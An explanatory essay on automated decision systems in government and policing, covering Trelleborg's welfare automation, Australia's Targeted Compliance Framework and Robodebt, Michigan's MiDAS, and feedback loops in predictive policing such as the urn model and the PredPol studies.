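# Automating institutional decisions: unforeseen feedback effects and the difficulty of going back

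## Automated decisions and what it takes to reverse them

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, a decision that an official, clerk or operator used to make. Governments use such systems to award benefits and pick tax returns for audit, banks use them to grant loans, and infrastructure operators use them to run equipment that once needed a person at the controls. Institutions adopt them to save time and money and to treat like cases alike. Their effects are hard to predict because the people they replace usually did more than make decisions. Reversing automation can also be far harder than introducing it, because staff adapt to the software once it is running, and institutions change their rules and other systems to fit it.

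### One claim, two offices

Swedish municipalities pay social assistance, a short-term benefit, to people whom no other support covers. The law sets a national norm for living costs, adds reasonable compensation for personal expenses, and expects applicants to do what they can to support themselves. In an ordinary office, a caseworker reads the form, asks for documents such as a rent contract or an invoice, and checks with other agencies what the applicant already receives. She then uses the discretion the law leaves her to judge which expenses are reasonable and whether the applicant has looked hard enough for work, since no table of figures settles these questions. She writes the decision and explains it to the applicant. If she has misread a payslip, that conversation may well reveal the mistake, and she can correct the file before the applicant considers an appeal.

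Trelleborg, a town of around 45,000 people in the far south of Sweden, was the country's first municipality to automate these decisions. *Digital Discretion* (Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, 2022) follows a claim through the new process. The applicant now gathers most of the facts herself, logging on with an electronic ID to enter her household, income, rent and other costs. At first the town asked for no proof and checked roughly one in ten applications; in May 2019 it began to require some documents with new claims. The platform offers the applicant an appointment the next day with a caseworker specialising in employment, who asks about her job search and draws up a plan of activities with her. Caseworkers exercise much of their remaining discretion in this meeting.

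A program then does the work a caseworker used to do. It logs in to the case-management system, copies the applicant's figures across, compares them with other agencies' records, checks that her activity plan is in force, and issues a positive, partly positive or negative decision. The developers built it by filming a caseworker at work and programming the same steps. The applicant gets a text message and an email when the decision is ready. If she does not understand a refusal, a civil servant at the City Hall help desk prints it out, goes through the grounds with her and explains how to appeal, but will not write the appeal. Caseworkers review whatever she submits, so they can still correct a mistake, but the applicant usually has to spot it first.

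The municipality reported that the program handled at least part of the work on 85% of digital applications and all of it on 30%. Refusals caused the most trouble. One manager told Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen in 2018 that an applicant might get a partly negative decision when a positive one was right. The town kept people working on the complicated cases.

The staff seem mostly content with the change. Svensson's *The Role of Discretion from the Perspective of Social Work Professionalism*, based on interviews in five Swedish municipalities, found caseworkers who said that automation can leave more time for meeting clients and that they felt more secure in using their discretion. This evidence is useful, but it gives only the staff's view. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen interviewed no applicants and did not test whether the decisions were fair or lawful. Access to the program does not make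 up for a missing explanation either. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation* reports that an analysis of the Trelleborg source code brought little transparency.

### How much the software decides, and how

Software can play a larger or smaller part in a decision. In decision support, it supplies a calculation, score or warning, and an official decides. In automation with human approval, the software proposes an outcome and an official confirms or overrides it. In end-to-end automation, nobody acts between the application and the result.

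These categories blur in use. An official who approves every proposal in ten seconds contributes little beyond a signature, which is why the definition above depends on what determines the outcome, not on who signs. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, report that some writers use the term "automated decision-making systems" for a similar reason, because it draws attention to the software's function of assisting or replacing human judgment rather than to its technique. The choice of term affects regulation. New York City convened a task force on automated decision systems in 2018, and for the first several months its members could not agree on what they were studying, including whether an Excel spreadsheet qualified. Under the functional definition, a spreadsheet qualifies if its output in effect decides the case.

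The software may follow written rules or a learned model. With written rules, somebody has specified what to do under each condition, such as paying the difference when income falls below the norm. With a learned model, a training procedure searches past cases for a pattern that links the inputs to some outcome, and the model then applies that pattern to new cases. Nobody wrote the pattern down, so it is harder to interpret and explain. Written rules are easier to inspect, though people who dislike the results may still blame the machine. When Stanford Medical Center's system for allocating Covid-19 vaccines put senior administrators ahead of frontline workers, staff blamed a "very complex algorithm". Levy and colleagues note that the algorithm had carried out exactly the rules that the decision-makers chose.

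### Feedback

A decision can change the conditions under which the institution makes later ones, creating a feedback loop. The loop is reinforcing if it amplifies a deviation and balancing if it shrinks one.

Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 100 claims in a month. The resulting appeals take up caseworkers' time, so they rush their other work and wrongly refuse 110 claims the next month and 121 the month after. This is a reinforcing loop, and at that rate the errors double in a little over seven months. Now suppose somebody reads the appeals, traces half of them to one badly drafted rule and has it rewritten. Wrong refusals fall to 50, and another round of the same work brings them to 25. This is a balancing loop. Which loop develops depends on whether the appeals reach someone with the time and authority to act on them. The terms describe the direction of change, not whether it is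 good or bad, and a balancing loop can also keep a bad arrangement in place.

### Switching off, restoring, repairing

Reversibility is how far, how fast and at what cost an institution can switch a system off, restore the service without it, and repair the harm it caused. An institution may be able to do one of these but not the others.

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, is an unusually well-documented case. It requires unemployed people on income support to attend appointments, search for jobs and complete other tasks. Those who repeatedly fail to do so face rising penalties that end in cancellation, after which they lose four weeks of payments and must apply again. Until April 2022, the law required officials to cancel payments if they found no reasonable excuse for the final failure. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may" in the law, so officials had to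 consider whether cancellation was right in the person's circumstances.

Parliament had created a choice about whether to cancel a job seeker's payment, but nobody changed the software to allow for it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an investigation by the official who examines complaints against federal agencies, describes the process. A decision-maker at Services Australia, the agency that delivers the payments, considered whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If not, the decision-maker recorded the failure, and the system immediately cancelled the payment. A person took part in every one of these cases without deciding whether to cancel the payment.

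The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which runs the framework, was able to switch off automatic cancellations, but it was slow to do so. Its head paused cancellations under the amended section on 4 July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found a significant delay between the discovery of the error and the pause. Another 45 people then lost their payments automatically under a different section, and the department did not pause cancellations under that section until 24 September.

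Restoring the service went much worse. The department had no lawful manual process to fall back on, so it stopped cancelling payments under these provisions. This was a relief for job seekers, who kept receiving their money, but it left the government unable to enforce its own rules. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte completed a review of the computer system and could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. Six months later, DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) still listed plans to add human decision-makers and remove automation where the law requires it as future work.

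DEWR restarted two elements on 26 October 2026 and expects to resume the rest in early 2027. The cancellations that began the affair are not among the two and have been paused since July 2024. The department's secretary told a Senate committee that the timetable reflected the "greater complexity" of making the remaining elements lawful, Shepparton News reported. The volume of cases probably adds to the difficulty. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, says more than 80,000 cancellations were made under the restarted rules in a single year before the pause, and doubts that the agencies have enough staff even to answer the extra phone calls. The centre campaigns against these penalties, but having an official weigh each case would mean reviewing cases on roughly that scale.

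The 985 unlawful decisions affected 964 people, 46% of whom were First Nations people, compared with an average of 16% among users of the employment service. By 1 December 2025 the government had repaid 604 of them a total of A$872,963.80, or about A$1,445 each. That is roughly four weeks of the basic payment, and it does little for someone who lost a tenancy in the meantime. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) judged the repayment scheme neither fair nor reasonable, because people who sought more had to find old records to prove losses that the agency's own error had caused. The Ombudsman also wanted the department to count non-economic losses.

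The hard part of reversing automation will differ from system to system. Australia could pause its software for a long time because stopping it left people with their money. If Trelleborg's program stopped, people waiting for rent money would be affected within days, and the town would depend on caseworkers who by 2019 took less part in ordinary decisions than they once had. The town still employs them for appeals and complicated refusals, which gives it a better chance of restoring the service than Australia had.

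### Collingridge's dilemma

Reversibility is how easily an institution can withdraw a system at a given moment. Entrenchment is the process by which withdrawal becomes harder over time, as people, rules and other systems come to depend on the system. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made an argument that connects the two.

According to Collingridge, avoiding a technology's unwanted effects requires that somebody know the technology has or will have them, and that somebody be able to change it. He thought these two conditions rarely hold at once. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people don't know enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was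 the car. In 1908 its design and use were still easy to alter, but nobody could have forecast the air pollution. Decades later everybody could see the pollution, but change was very difficult. Collingridge attributed the difficulty to interdependence, since changing one developed technology means changing many others.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, explains that the effects of a new technology become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. An institution therefore learns about a system's effects through the same process that makes the system hard to reverse.

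Croy (1996) argued in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that Collingridge's dilemma presents only two extremes, while most technologies fall between them. In 1990, nobody could predict everything that would follow from the electric car, but people could predict far more about it than their predecessors in 1908 could about the car. Knowledge of a technology's effects comes by degrees, so the useful question is how much people know at a given stage.

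The Australian case supports Croy's argument. Anyone who compared the amendment's wording with the program could have seen the flaw in the cancellations from the day the amendment took effect. But the department's policy staff assumed that its lawyers understood the automation, the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment, and neither group checked. Collingridge's argument is no excuse for this failure to use available knowledge. The case better supports his point about the difficulty of late change, because Deloitte traced some of the harm to latent design flaws and to the unexpected consequences of successive system changes.

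The effects of automating decisions are hard to foresee for two kinds of reasons. Officials do work that no job description records, so an institution cannot easily list in advance what it will lose with them, and a system's decisions shape the data that managers would use to judge it. Changing the system becomes harder over time because contracts, laws and connected software accumulate around it, staff lose practice, and a failure in automated infrastructure can sustain itself after its original cause has gone. Lost practice contributes to both problems, since a caseworker who no longer decides claims is less able to take the work back and less likely to notice when the software gets one wrong.

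## Why the effects of replacing officials are hard to foresee

Much of officials' unrecorded work consists of small judgments about individual cases. The best-known account of these judgments is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. He uses the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees, such as welfare workers and police officers, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits and penalties. Lipsky argued that their decisions, their routines and the devices they invent to cope with uncertainty and overwork "effectively become the public policies they carry out". If he is right, a program written from the statute alone will carry out a different policy from the one the officials did.

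Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how this discretion changed as two Dutch agencies computerised. The officials who awarded student grants once knew most of their applicants. They estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts, and sometimes rang a student's college to ask how she was getting on. They could also be arbitrary. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a student who drove to the office might get nothing. Computers took over parts of this work from the mid-1960s. Automating one step forced the agency to standardise the steps before it, so by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. After 1986 they mostly typed forms into the computer, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

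The Netherlands also automated its traffic fines in 1990. Before then, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign was missing. Under the new system, a camera recorded the number plate, a computer issued a fixed fine, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign. Officials had also learned about missing signs through the old procedure, although this was probably not in anyone's job description.

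Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion has moved to the people who design the software. Statutes contain vague terms that somebody has to define before a computer can apply them. The designers of the student-grant system, for instance, turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their reading of the law. Unlike a caseworker, a designer who misreads a rule may never meet anyone affected by the mistake.

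Bovens and Zouridis saw some benefits in the change. Software does not apply an official's personal views, such as those about girls who sew. They also cite research in which the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when an expert system supported the whole decision. Most errors in that research occurred when the system covered only part of the case and civil servants relied on it too heavily.

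### One mistake in every file

Suppose 100 officials each decide 100 claims a year under a new rule, and each has a 5% chance of misreading it. On average, five will misread it and get 500 of the 10,000 decisions wrong. The number who misread it will almost always be between one and nine, so the agency can plan for a few hundred bad decisions a year.

If one programmer implements the same rule, also with a 5% chance of misreading it, the average is still 500 bad decisions, but there is a 95% chance of none and a 5% chance of 10,000. An agency that has only seen scattered mistakes by its staff has no experience of getting all 10,000 decisions wrong. Real offices fall somewhere between these two cases, because officials who share a manual also share its mistakes.

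Repeated errors can also be harder to notice. When officials disagree, two people in the same position get different answers, and one of them has a reason to complain. When software makes a mistake, it gives both of them the same wrong answer, so supervisors lose the clue that inconsistent decisions used to provide. Consistency is still a good reason to automate, and once someone finds the mistake, it can be corrected for all future cases at once, which is much easier than retraining 100 people.

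### What old cases leave out

An agency can test a program on closed files and count how often it reaches the same decision as the official. This test is useful, but it does not show how people will behave once the program is running. The people in the old files dealt with an official who phoned them and asked questions, while people under the new system get a letter telling them to log on. Some will never open the letter, others will misunderstand it, and a few will pay a bill they do not owe because they are frightened. The old files also contain evidence collected by officials, such as payslips from an employer, which the new process may never collect. A trial on live cases can show how people respond, provided that the agency reviews the results before expanding the system.

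### Merton's five causes

All of this concerns automation in particular, but any deliberate action can have effects that nobody intended. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) and gave five causes:

- Ignorance. People do not know enough to predict the result, sometimes because finding out would take more time than they have.
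- Error. They misjudge the situation or choose the wrong action. Often they assume that whatever worked before will work again.
- The "imperious immediacy of interest". They want the intended result so badly that they do not consider any others.
- Basic values. They believe that their values require the action, so they do not ask what else will follow from it.
- Self-defeating prediction. A public forecast changes what people do, and the forecast turns out false as a result.

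Merton did not assume that unanticipated effects are bad. His list of their causes is useful here because only one of them, ignorance, is simply a lack of knowledge. People who act from strong interest or conviction may have the relevant facts and still be surprised by the effects.

### Robodebt

Australia pays income support by the fortnight and reduces it as the recipient's earnings rise. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to look for people who had under-reported their earnings and recover overpayments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated how the scheme went wrong. Most of the following account comes from the overview of its report, as reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

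For years, the Department of Human Services, since renamed Services Australia, had compared recipients' declarations with employers' reports to the tax office. It picked out about 20,000 files a year with the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer then checked each file, contacted the recipient to look for a simple explanation, and if necessary required the employer to supply exact payment records. The department could raise a debt only after these steps.

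Robodebt removed the officer. The software sent the recipient a figure from the tax office, with instructions to confirm or correct it online. If she did not reply, agreed with the figure or could not explain the difference, the software divided the income evenly over the fortnights in the period her employer had reported. It recorded an overpayment for each fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit she had received. The department often added a 10% penalty, and it could send debt collectors or take the money from her tax refund.

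The following example, which uses invented and simplified benefit rates, shows how this could create a false debt. Suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. A woman works from July to December, earns A$1,600 in each of 13 fortnights, and claims nothing. In January she begins a course, and for the next 13 fortnights she earns nothing and receives the full benefit, A$6,500 in all. She has declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

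Her employer has told the tax office only that she earned A$20,800 in the financial year. The software divides this by 26 to get A$800 a fortnight and treats this as her income in every fortnight of her course. Because A$800 is A$650 above the limit, it calculates that her benefit should have been A$325 lower each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights the debt is A$4,225, and the penalty brings it to A$4,647.50. If the employer had reported the dates July to December, the same software would have calculated no debt, but employers only had to report the year. Students were particularly at risk because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide, as an expert witness to the inquiry explained in Austaxpolicy.

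The woman could clear her name by producing payslips. The department was asking about income from as long as five years earlier, though at the start of the scheme it told people on its website to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and others would not help. Compliance officers had the legal power to make an employer answer, but the department left the job of proof to recipients, who had no such power. It also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

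In trials in 2015, only about 40% of recipients contacted the department. The department launched the online system nationally in September 2016 without properly evaluating those trials. The last part of a limited release had covered around 1,000 recipients, and the department was now sending 20,000 letters a week. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online process. Some of them had confirmed their correct annual income online without any warning that the software would spread it over months when they had not worked.

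The department made a subtler mistake in forecasting the savings. It had found 866,857 discrepancies in the records for three financial years and expected to recover about A$1.1 billion from them. At the old pace, officers would have needed 43 years to review that many files. But they had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most promising ones from each year, and the Royal Commission thought these had probably yielded most of the money. The software was left with the cases that officers had passed over, many for good reason. This is the common form of Merton's error, because the department expected a method to keep working on files quite unlike those it had worked on before.

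### Five years of warnings

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, identified the main defect before the scheme existed. In late 2014 they advised that the law required the department to look at actual fortnightly income, and that averaging might not comply. Policy advice also stated that debts calculated by averaging might be wrong. In February 2015 Human Services told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. But the Cabinet proposal that officials drafted by 3 March did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same and that no legislation was needed. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March as one of 51 budget proposals in the social services portfolio, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

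Within four months of the national launch, the media were widely reporting wrong debts and a young man's suicide. In December 2016, the main council of welfare charities wrote to the minister to explain how averaging produced the wrong debts. Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements, so it could evidently switch the system off. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then.

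Instead the scheme survived an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which later examined the Targeted Compliance Framework. Social Services gave the Ombudsman new legal advice that supported averaging. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning and untruthfully said that Human Services had since changed the design to meet it. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the debts the system raised were accurate based on the available information. Ministers and officials used this report for years to answer critics.

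The scheme continued to draw criticism. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that in July 2017 a director at the tax office asked Human Services how it was using the office's data and told it to "cease and desist" until it gave an assurance. Members of the appeals tribunal set aside individual debts because an average could not prove what anyone had earned. Human Services dealt with those cases one at a time and kept averaging in the others. It did not appeal, though an appeal might have settled the law, and few outsiders could see the pattern because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. In August 2018 a law firm sent Social Services a draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody acted on it or asked for a final version.

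Two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income. On 19 November, about five years after the first legal warning, the minister announced that the government would stop raising debts on averaged income alone.

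The government refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people, an average of about A$1,960 each, and cancelled debts worth A$1.751 billion. It also settled a class action, whose members received about A$112 million in 2022. The law firm that had brought the case appealed in 2024, and the court approved a new settlement with a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) put the whole settlement at A$548.5 million and set a deadline of 6 March 2026 for members to register or lose their claim. About 125,000 people registered and will share the compensation, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That is only about a third of the number who got refunds, and the compensation averages roughly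 A$3,800 each.

The New Daily puts Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that contained it was meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

### Two American comparisons

Michigan had already tried something similar with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, a US$47 million program that its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and bring in revenue. In October 2013 the program began deciding fraud cases by itself. It also searched six years of old claims, as far back as 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

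By August 2015 MiDAS had produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reported that an initial state review found an error rate of 93%. According to InsuranceNewsNet, this figure covers only findings that no human had reviewed, though people often quote it as if it applied to everything the program did. A later review of 62,784 accusations against 49,910 people reversed 85% of the accusations, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). That result fits the estimate by the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) that the program wrongly accused about 40,000 people.

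The State of Michigan (2022) announced a US$20 million settlement of a claim that it had taken money from people's wages and tax refunds without due process. The case lasted nearly nine years, and Bridge Michigan reports that just over 3,000 people will share the money. Most of the people the agency accused got nothing from the settlement, though the agency had separately announced US$20.8 million in refunds.

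MiDAS and Robodebt both removed the official who decided whether a suspicion should lead to a penalty, and then applied the new procedure to years of old records. Only Michigan produced an error rate, because it reviewed the accusations. Australia refunded every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, which was quicker and kinder to the people affected, but meant that nobody knew how many of them had owed something. People accused under MiDAS were suing Michigan in 2015, a year before Robodebt's national launch, which makes it hard to argue that Robodebt's failure was unimaginable.

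Similar errors still happen. Medicaid is the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, and states use complex computer systems to decide who qualifies. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026), in *'I just wanted to give up'*, a July report for NPR, describe a history of errors in these systems and many new changes to make them comply with President Trump's tax and domestic policy law. Marie Noon, of Brighton, Michigan, was eligible in 2025, but a fault in the state's system led to a denial that took her months to get reversed. Noon, a former bank manager who is good with computers, wanted to give up several times.

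Noon's case suggests why an agency may underestimate such errors, although one case cannot establish how common they are. If someone with Noon's skills nearly abandoned a valid claim, other people presumably do abandon theirs, and an agency that counts errors by counting successful challenges will miss those errors. The new law adds a difficulty that Robodebt did not have, since programmers must change a large existing system under pressure, and a mistake in one change can affect people the change was not meant to affect.

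### Unknown or ignored

Robodebt looks like a poor example of unforeseeable effects. Lawyers foresaw the central problem in 2014, and anyone with an irregular job could have found it with a few minutes of arithmetic. On this view, the people responsible lacked the will to act on the problem, and talk of complexity only gives them an excuse.

This is largely right about the legal defect. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a manager at Human Services intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services as they prepared the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and that a Social Services official intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct. But it cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it, and its investigation covered only particular events, so deliberate deception does not explain everyone's conduct. Merton's causes help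 explain the rest. The savings depended on taking officers out of the process, which gave officials a strong interest in not reopening the question. The minister for social services had also promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and a government that believes it is recovering taxpayers' money from cheats will be slow to check whether that belief is true.

People inside the government knew of the problems throughout, but this knowledge often failed to reach those with the power to stop the scheme. Officials left a warning out of the Cabinet committee's papers, so the committee could not consider it. The Ombudsman had the 2014 advice, but also a false account of why it no longer applied.

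Nobody knew about some of the other problems, but ordinary checks would have revealed them. The software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. The department had not tested the screens on users before the launch and planned to do so in 2017. It had collected data on how many people responded to its letters but did not consider what the figure implied. Its front-line staff might have told it much more, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia genuinely consult such staff when it designs new programs.

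If Parliament had made averaging lawful in 2015, the legal warnings would have had no force, but some effects would still have been predictable. The scheme would still have billed people for money they had needed and properly received, and the department could still have predicted from its trials that most would not respond. Other effects would have been harder to predict. The department did not expect the online system to fail so badly that it would have to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries, which reduced the saving. Nor could it easily have known how many people would pay debts they did not owe because they could not face disproving them.

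The Royal Commission concluded that some people had undoubtedly paid money they did not owe, and that nobody knew how many of the debts would have been too small to be worth collecting once payslips were obtained. Compliance officers used to obtain those payslips. After the department removed the officers from the process, it had a record of the debts its software had raised but much less of the evidence needed to check them.

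## How decisions shape the data used for later decisions

Robodebt applied one written rule, so the debts it had already raised did not change how it calculated new ones. Institutions that use a learned model usually retrain it on newer records, many of which exist only because of the earlier model's decisions. If inspectors go to one district because a model selected it, the faults they find there give the next version of the model more evidence against that district than against places nobody inspected.

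Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort these effects into five kinds according to what the decision changes. The five cover every example in the 24 papers they reviewed. All of them can occur in lending:

- Sampling loop: the decision changes who applies. A bank refuses most people from one suburb, and their neighbours stop asking for loans.
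- Individual loop: the decision changes the person. A plumber who gets a loan for a van can take on more work, so she is better able to repay the next loan.
- Feature loop: the decision changes what the records show about the person. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it.
- Model loop: the decision changes which cases enter the training data. The bank finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to her.
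- Outcome loop: the decision changes the result that the model was trying to predict. The bank charges a risky borrower more interest, and the larger payments make her more likely to default.

Because of these loops, a rule that is fair at launch can become unfair later. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulates a bank that approves equal shares of applicants from two groups, one of which has lower credit scores on average. If members of that group default more often, their scores fall faster. Applicants the bank refuses may apply elsewhere, and the extra credit checks lower their scores further. The two groups' approval rates can then diverge even though nobody has changed the rule, and an auditor who tested it only at launch would miss this.

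### The urn model

Predictive policing uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model of this process that is simple enough to solve. In the model, one officer visits one of two areas, A or B, each day and records any crime she finds. The aim is to match patrols to crime, so that an area with 60% of the crime gets 60% of the visits.

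An urn of coloured balls stands for the crime records, with red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching area. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour. She therefore chooses where to go based on the records, and adds only crimes she finds in the areas she visits.

Suppose crime is equally common in both areas. Each should get half the visits, but A's long-run share of visits is random, and the probability of each outcome depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With 60 red balls and 40 black ones left over from earlier policing, A's long-run share averages 60% and will usually lie between 50% and 70%. Collecting more data does not reliably correct the old imbalance. If the officer chose her area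 by tossing a coin instead, the records would eventually show that crime was equally common in both areas.

Now suppose the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance in B. A should get 10/21 of the visits, or 47.6%. Ensign and colleagues proved that A gets none in the long run. B's records grow slightly faster, which brings B more visits, and nothing in the model counteracts this.

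This proof is about the end state of the process, which can take a very long time to reach. If each area starts with 100 records, A will typically still have half as many as B when the two have about 307,000 between them. At one visit a day, reaching that total takes roughly 8,000 years. The process moves faster when the crime rates differ more and when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using drug-use estimates of 3.69 incidents a day in the busier area and 2.82 in the other. Each record had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. The busier area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share climbed towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

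Police also learn about crimes from residents, who can report them whether or not an officer is nearby. These reports pull patrols back towards the neglected area. If B has more crime than A, then A's long-run share of visits, x*, is

x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ]

Here λ is A's correct share, and κ compares the weight of residents' reports with the gap in discovered crime:

κ = w_r(r_A + r_B) / [w_d(d_B − d_A)]

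The weights w_r and w_d, for reports and discoveries, add up to 1. The r's are the rates at which residents report crimes in each area, and the d's are the rates at which a visiting officer discovers them. If both rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, and reports and discoveries have equal weight, κ is 0.105/0.005, or 21, and x* is 11 − √111. A then gets 46.4% of the visits, close to the correct 47.6%. With the same rates but a weight of 0.9 on discoveries, κ falls to about 2.33 and A's share of visits falls to 37.6%. At a weight of 0.99, A's share is 9%.

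Police activity shapes the records of some crimes more than others. Burglary victims often call the police, but people who buy drugs rarely report the purchase, so drug records consist largely of what officers discover.

Ensign and colleagues also found a way to correct the records before they enter the forecast. If the officer spends 90% of her days in A, the department discards 90% of the crimes she discovers there and 10% of those she discovers in B. Suppose she makes 1,000 visits and has a 10% chance of finding a crime on each, wherever she goes. She finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, the department keeps nine from each, and the records correctly show equal rates. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to answers from a group they have oversampled. Residents' reports do not depend on where the officer went, so they need no correction.

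A police department could use this method without access to the forecasting software's code, because the method changes only the software's inputs. However, it discards 82 of the 100 records in this example, and it cannot help with an area that the officer never visits. The proof also assumes that officers discover crimes at the true rate in each area. If they search people more readily in one area than in the other, the corrected records will still be wrong.

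### Oakland, Los Angeles and Baltimore

PredPol, a commercial program, forecasts crime from the type, place and time of past crimes. Its algorithm comes from research on earthquakes. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate in the same place, just as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. According to The Markup (2021), the company said that leaving out data on race removed the risk of civil rights violations found in rival systems.

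Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug crime records. They estimated drug use from a national health survey and found it spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income districts had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, even though estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. Leaving out race did not prevent this, because the locations in the records were strongly correlated with race.

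This result shows an old bias passing into new forecasts, which can happen without any feedback. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac ran another simulation that added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent police. The gap between the forecasts for those places and the forecasts for everywhere else then kept growing. The 20% was an assumption, and The Markup points out that the study used no predictions that PredPol had made for a police force. HRDAG replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the loop does not depend on the estimates of drug use, because the algorithm would make even representative records unrepresentative. That is a fair defense of the mechanism, but it doesn't establish how many extra crimes real patrols record, which determines how strong the loop is.

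*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised field trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day an algorithm and a human analyst each marked 20 small target areas on a map, and officers received one of the two maps at random, without knowing whose it was. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's days. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but those areas also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

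The trial is good evidence that the algorithm's maps did not skew arrests more than the analysts' maps did, but it provides little evidence about feedback. The forecasts used burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims mostly report, so additional drug arrests could not have influenced them. Because the two maps alternated at random from day to day, they presumably drew on the same growing set of crime records, and a slow distortion of those records would have affected both. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest, and that they could not tell whether arrests were biased to begin with. They write that pessimism may be warranted if forecasts use arrests or crimes that police have discretion to pursue. Independent trials are also desirable because PredPol grew out of research by Brantingham's team, according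 to the American Mathematical Society.

Policing also had feedback loops before PredPol. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared the program with hot-spot policing, the older practice of patrolling wherever recorded crimes cluster. The study simulated 300 days in Baltimore using the city's crime records, in eight scenarios that varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted. PredPol's patrols detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight scenarios. In six, they also produced the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in policing relative to crime.

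Over time, the inequality of patrols between individual neighbourhoods grew in all eight scenarios under PredPol, in six under a hot-spot method that used only the past month's crimes, and in three under one that used a longer record. A city that ran a short trial might therefore choose the program that would distribute patrols least equally among its neighbourhoods in the long run.

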